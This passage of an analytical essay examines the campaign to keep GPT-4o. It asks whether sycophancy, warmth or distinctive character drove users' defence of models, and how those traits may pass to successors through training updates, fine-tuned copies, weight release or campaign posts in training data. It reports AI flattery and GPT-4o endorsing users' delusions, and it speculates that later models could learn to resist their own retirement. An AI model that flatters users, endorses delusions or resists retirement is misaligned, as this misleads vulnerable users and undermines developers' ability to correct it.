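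GPT-3.5 is a problem for both this explanation and the one based on flattery. It powered ChatGPT for longer than GPT-4o did, and its API version scored higher than GPT-4o on both sycophancy and user retention, yet its removal in 2024 produced nothing like #Keep4o. Its users may not have minded because the replacement was better at almost everything, or because fewer people were confiding in chatbots then. Conversely, Claude 3 Opus had far fewer users than ChatGPT's default model but still inspired enough devotion to influence Anthropic.

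Time in use and number of users probably explain much of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI could test this by comparing how many equally frequent users of each model complained or cancelled after 13 February.

### Which campaigns become known

The known cases are not a fair sample of protests, because journalists are more likely to write about someone grieving for an AI partner than about a developer whose software has stopped working. For instance, the unanswered forum post about GPT-4o's last API versions probably reached only developers.

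An invented example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose users mount 40 campaigns, 10 about an emotional bond and 30 about work. If the press covers eight of the emotional campaigns and three of the work campaigns, readers will see 11 campaigns, 73% of them emotional, when the true share is 25%. Such selective coverage could make emotionally engaging models seem to attract more defenders than they do. It is less relevant to sycophancy, which a reporter can't see in a petition.

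### Which trait fits best?

Sycophancy is a poor predictor of which models users defended. GPT-4o is the only model in the table that was both clearly flattering and strongly defended, and users accepted the loss of other flattering models. Warmth and emotional engagement are better predictors. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Replika all drew people into personal conversation, and in each case the company restored or kept at least part of what users valued. But GPT-3.5 scored higher for user retention than any of the defended models, so users can't have been responding to a general habit of offering friendship.

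Distinctive character is the more promising explanation for why users defend a model. Claude 3 Opus was known for its monologues and GPT-4.5 for its prose, and many of GPT-4o's defenders said that no other model sounded like it. A model with an ordinary manner is easy to replace, which may be why GPT-3.5's retirement drew little protest. Distinctive character would also explain why people defended models as different as GPT-4o and Opus.

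Anyone can find a distinctive character in a model after people have rallied round it. To test the idea, a developer would have to measure distinctiveness before announcing a retirement. It could show regular users unlabelled replies from several models and record how often they recognised the one they used. If the most recognisable models then drew the most protest per user, whether or not they flattered, campaigns would be selecting for character, and would preserve sycophancy only in models whose character included it.

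## Do the defended traits reach later models?

GPT-4o's defenders failed to keep it in ChatGPT, so their campaign can have a lasting effect only through other models. OpenAI could have built GPT-4o's traits into its successors, users could have trained other models to imitate it, and text by or about GPT-4o could have entered the data that later models learn from. But OpenAI has trained its newer models against some of those traits.

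### A warmer GPT-5

OpenAI began changing GPT-5 within a week of the protest. Altman wrote on 12 August 2025 that the updated model should be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry* (2025). OpenAI wanted to bring back some of the warmth that campaigners missed, but the words in brackets suggest it wanted a form that the majority, who hadn't campaigned, would also like.

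OpenAI released the update later that month, saying that GPT-5 had felt too formal and would now add small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company as saying that the changes were subtle and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality.

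If that is right, OpenAI gave GPT-5 some of GPT-4o's warmth without its flattery. OpenAI's own test should be sensitive enough to detect the difference. GPT-4o had scored 0.145 for sycophancy and its replacement 0.052. If the warmer GPT-5 had closed half of that gap, it would have scored about 0.10, nearly twice its earlier score. But OpenAI announced the result without giving any scores, so outsiders can't check it.

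The update also raises the question of how praising users' messages differs from sycophancy, and Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't explained this. The difference depends on whether the praise is deserved. Suppose a user asks 100 questions, 30 of them good, and the model replies "Good question" to those 30 and to 30 others. Half of its praise is undeserved, even if it never agrees with a false statement. A test that measures only agreement would show no rise in sycophancy.

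### GPT-5.1 and after

In its January 2026 retirement notice, OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It listed improvements to personality, better support for creative work and more ways to customise how ChatGPT responds. The notice is the clearest evidence that defending an old model changed newer ones. However, OpenAI wanted the same users to accept the retirement, so it had a reason to present the new models as an answer to their complaints.

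The notice also leaves open how OpenAI used the feedback. Its staff could have left the flattery out if they read the complaints and wrote a friendlier description of the personality they wanted, but they could have passed it on unintentionally if they trained the new models on replies that GPT-4o's fans had rated highly.

One published result does look like a defended trait reaching a later model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* explains that the company had begun to test every new model for emotional reliance before release. According to *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, a commentary on LessWrong, OpenAI's figures showed that GPT-5.1 did worse on emotional reliance and mental health than the October version of GPT-5. The commentary adds that the earlier change, between August and October, was much bigger.

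GPT-5.1 is the first model that OpenAI says GPT-4o's users helped to shape, so a worse score for emotional reliance is what we would expect if emotional engagement had passed to it. But this is one release, and retraining often shifts a model's scores slightly for unrelated reasons. The word "glazes" in the commentary's title is a judgment of the model's manner, not a measurement.

In tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 endorsed users' delusions roughly a third as often as GPT-4o did, so at least one of GPT-4o's faults has become less common in a later model. The tests don't measure everyday flattery, and they predate the GPT-6 models, which OpenAI began rolling out to ChatGPT users worldwide on 7 October 2026.

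### Training against dependence

OpenAI was working against emotional engagement at the same time as it was making its models warmer. It consulted more than 170 mental health experts for the GPT-5 update of 3 October 2025. According to Search Engine Journal, the updated model should recognise when someone is treating it as their main source of emotional support and encourage them to seek other people and professional help.

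On a set of deliberately difficult conversations with users who showed signs of delusion or mania, the share of replies that kept to OpenAI's rules rose from 27% for the August version to 93% for the October version. The improvement on emotional reliance was similarly large. The October version also did better in nearly every other category of disallowed content, though by smaller margins, and resisted more attempts to trick it into breaking the rules. It was no more accurate on short factual questions, answering 44% correctly compared with 46% for the August version. OpenAI gave no sycophancy score for either version, so the update might have made the model more or less flattering.

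The August version in this comparison dates from 15 August, two days after Dataconomy reported that OpenAI was still working on the warmer personality, so it may be the warmed GPT-5 and not the original. If so, a model that OpenAI said was no more sycophantic than before failed about half of the hard cases on emotional reliance. That wouldn't show that the warmth caused the failures, because OpenAI hasn't published a score for the earlier version.

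OpenAI says that discouraging this kind of dependence is now a standard expectation for its future models, according to Search Engine Journal. In the arithmetic of selection, this expectation corresponds to d, the number of points a developer removes from each generation. Because it applies to every generation, it can outweigh a campaign, which may push only once. If feedback from GPT-4o's fans added 0.5 points of emotional engagement to the next model, and OpenAI then removed 0.3 points in each of three generations, the third successor would end up 0.4 points below where it would have been with neither influence.

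GPT-4o's defenders noticed the change. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that they complained GPT-5.2 wasn't on the same wavelength, partly because its guardrails discouraged the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. These users had every reason to look for GPT-4o in its successor, so their disappointment is good evidence that something they valued hadn't carried over. We can't tell from it whether they missed the model's warmth, its flattery or its willingness to play a partner.

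OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists safeguards in long conversations among the things the company was still trying to improve. People form attachments through long use, so GPT-4o's successors may be most like it in the conversations where the similarity matters most.

User pressure can also weaken the guardrails. In an October 2025 interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that OpenAI had annoyed most of its users by restricting ChatGPT. He said the company now had protections for people in a mental health crisis and would again allow adults some of the role-play and creative writing it had blocked. In the January notice, OpenAI also promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses". These changes would lower d. But Altman was describing annoyance across the whole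 user base, most of whom had never joined a campaign, and he defended the looser rules as treating adults like adults.

### Sending emotional messages to another model

OpenAI first announced its routing system on 2 September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, as part of a 120-day plan that also included parental controls. Wu quotes the company as saying it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". The system was originally meant to help people in acute distress. The Decoder reported that by late September it was rerouting any conversation that turned to sensitive or emotional topics, and that users had identified one of the stricter models it used as "gpt-5-chat-safety".

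Routing emotional messages away from GPT-4o could also reduce what later models learn from it. Suppose a subscriber sends GPT-4o 10 emotional messages a day and the system diverts 8 of them to a stricter model. Any thumbs-up on those 8 replies would reward the stricter model's manner. If OpenAI trained a successor on such ratings, only the other 2 exchanges could teach it GPT-4o's way of handling emotional messages.

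### Campaign pressure or commercial pull?

OpenAI had reasons to make its models warm before anyone campaigned to preserve them. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of why people liked GPT-4o so much. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two replies and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI used their choices in training. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, so the method seems to have made the model more likeable without making it much more capable.

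This signal is far larger than any campaign. If ChatGPT collected just one million comparisons a day, it would have gathered about 243 million during Wu's eight-month collection, or nearly 4,000 for every post Wu counted. It also represents ordinary users better, because people who would never post about a model still click on the reply they like. OpenAI was also still interested in it. According to the Journal, Altman referred to user signals of this kind in a memo written while the company was trying to fend off Google.

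A campaign can still show a company whether people would grieve if a model disappeared, which it can't learn from their choices between two replies. The protest over GPT-4o gave OpenAI information that it hadn't got from its own data. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and had its usage figures, told The Verge that he hadn't expected users to be so strongly attached to the model, as Dataconomy reported.

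OpenAI promised a warmer GPT-5 within days of the complaints, which suggests that the protest brought the update forward. But many people who did not want GPT-4o back also found GPT-5 stiff, and OpenAI's comparisons and A/B tests would probably have revealed this within weeks. The campaign may therefore only have made the change happen sooner. Its effect on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had months to develop, is even harder to determine. OpenAI could find out by checking whether its usage data from before 7 August 2025 already pointed towards a warmer model.

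### Letting users choose the warmth

By January 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a base style such as Friendly and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm separately. *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* welcomed the idea of such controls. They let users select for warmth by changing a setting instead of having to defend a warm model, and the developer can retire the old model without taking the warmth away.

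The developer still chooses the default, and many people never change it. In the following invented example, the warm setting scores 7 for warmth and the cool setting 2, while the default starts at 4:

| | Use warm setting | Use default | Use cool setting | Average warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 80% | 10% | 4.1 |
| Twice as many choose warm | 20% | 70% | 10% | 4.4 |
| Developer raises the default to 5 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 4.9 |

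If twice as many people choose the warm setting, the average rises by 0.3 points, while a one-point change to the default raises it by 0.8. A campaign that persuaded OpenAI to change the default would do more to spread the trait than thousands of users changing their own settings.

Personalisation settings also concentrate a trait among the users who choose it, so if warmth still brings some sycophancy with it, the extra sycophancy will go to those who asked for a warmer model. Some of them will be lonely or sad, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that making models warmer increased their mistakes most when users expressed sadness. OpenAI's rule that personalisation must not override its more important principles is meant to prevent this, but its success depends on how well the company has separated warmth from sycophancy.

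The new controls didn't end the campaign. They were available before the January notice, and campaign posts peaked in February. Some users who wanted GPT-4o itself tried to make their own version of it.

### Copies of GPT-4o

The simplest do-it-yourself version is a private chat program that sends messages to GPT-4o through the API. Quiroz-Gutierrez found users setting these up in February 2026, days before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. The programs give access to GPT-4o itself, not a copy, and work only while OpenAI keeps the API version running. The API snapshots that remained after 17 February were older than the version people had been using in ChatGPT. According to ITHome, the campaigner BlueBeba was still holding live video conversations with GPT-4o in October 2026.

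In autumn 2025 people also reported seeing a paid advertisement on Reddit for a service that offered to "revive" GPT-4o. Such a service could have been passing messages to OpenAI's API, in which case it would lose the model when OpenAI ended API access to it.

Training another model to imitate GPT-4o would give a more lasting result. The software project *Keep4o*, which shares the movement's name, describes how to do this. A user downloads their ChatGPT history, converts it into training examples, optionally has a language model clean them up, and fine-tunes a model on them. The aim is to reproduce GPT-4o's tone, answer structure and refusals, and when it asks for clarification.

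This could plausibly copy GPT-4o's manner. Ibrahim and colleagues made their models much warmer with only 3,667 replies, about a year's worth for someone who received ten a day. A copy trained on GPT-4o's real replies would also learn any flattery they contained. It wouldn't gain GPT-4o's knowledge, and a chat history that runs past September 2025 will include replies from the stricter models that OpenAI's routing system used.

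Few sources document how closely such copies resemble GPT-4o. The *Keep4o* project's introduction describes a method but reports no results, and Quiroz-Gutierrez doesn't say how many people had succeeded. A user who has spent weeks building a copy of a lost companion is also a poor judge of how similar it is. A fair test would show several regular GPT-4o users unlabelled replies from the copy and from GPT-4o's API version, and ask them which was which.

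The comparison with natural selection still fits copies best, because only people who loved the model will make them, and no developer trains the next version against their wishes. Probably few people would use them. If 10,000 people used copies that scored 8 for sycophancy, while 800 million used models that scored 3, the copies would raise the average across all users by about 0.00006 points. Almost all of the effect would be on the people using the copies.

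### What OpenAI would lose by releasing the weights

An imitation reproduces only part of GPT-4o. Campaigners have asked OpenAI to release the weights, which would give anyone who obtained them the whole model, including every trait that OpenAI has since tried to train out.

OpenAI can correct a model on its own servers by changing the system prompt, replacing the weights, sending certain messages to another model or withdrawing the model. None of these would affect a copy that somebody runs at home, so OpenAI's d in the arithmetic of selection would be zero for these copies.

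With GPT-4o's weights, researchers outside OpenAI could measure its sycophancy without relying on the company's reports, and could try to reduce it. For example, they could find the pattern in the model's activations that goes with agreeing with false claims and subtract it, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did in other models. Each user would choose between the corrected and uncorrected versions. Those who thought GPT-4o had never flattered them would have little reason to choose the corrected one, and someone else could release a version that flattered more.

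### Campaign posts as training data

Later models may also learn from the campaign itself. Developers collect much of their pre-training text from the internet, and Lopez found users posting manifestos explicitly intended for future training data. GPT-4o seems to have written some of the appeals itself. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces a post by roon, the OpenAI staff member, who said he had received private messages asking for GPT-4o back and that many were "clearly written by 4o". He based this on their style and gave no count. The most likely explanation is that users asked GPT-4o to help write the messages, as people do with other letters.

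Private messages wouldn't normally reach a training set, but public posts written the same way could. The quantity is small, though. If the 61,846 posts in Wu's collection averaged 40 words, they would contain about 2.5 million words, or about one word in four million in a training set of 10 trillion words.

GPT-4o's ordinary conversations have probably left far more text online than the campaign has. In August 2025, according to Platformer, the Wall Street Journal analysed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted publicly since May 2023. It found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional or otherworldly claims to users who seemed to believe them. If the conversations averaged 4,000 words, all 96,000 together would contain about 150 times as many words as the campaign posts. Not all of them involved GPT-4o, but people had posted them before the campaign began, so later models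 could have learned GPT-4o's manner from them even without the campaign.

Campaign posts could matter more for what they teach about the campaign. A model can learn a fact from relatively few documents, and it could learn from these posts that users loved GPT-4o, that it comforted them, and that their protest brought it back. A later model could conceivably draw on this when a user asks how to prevent its retirement. But this argument rests on how models learn in general. To establish the effect, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the campaign's text and one without, and compare how warm, flattering and resistant to retirement they were.

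Commentary on the campaign sometimes credits Altman with saying that the episode is now part of the training data. The remark is hard to verify, and it doesn't appear in his October 2025 interview in Conversations with Tyler. There he worried more generally that if the whole world talked to one model and the model learned from the world, it might subtly persuade people of something without anyone intending it. He didn't mention the campaign to save GPT-4o. Even if he made the remark elsewhere, it would show only that text about the episode is in the data, not that it changes how a model behaves.

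OpenAI can also counteract what its models learn from this text, because it penalises sycophancy in post-training. But the posts are public, so any developer can collect them, including one that doesn't test for sycophancy.
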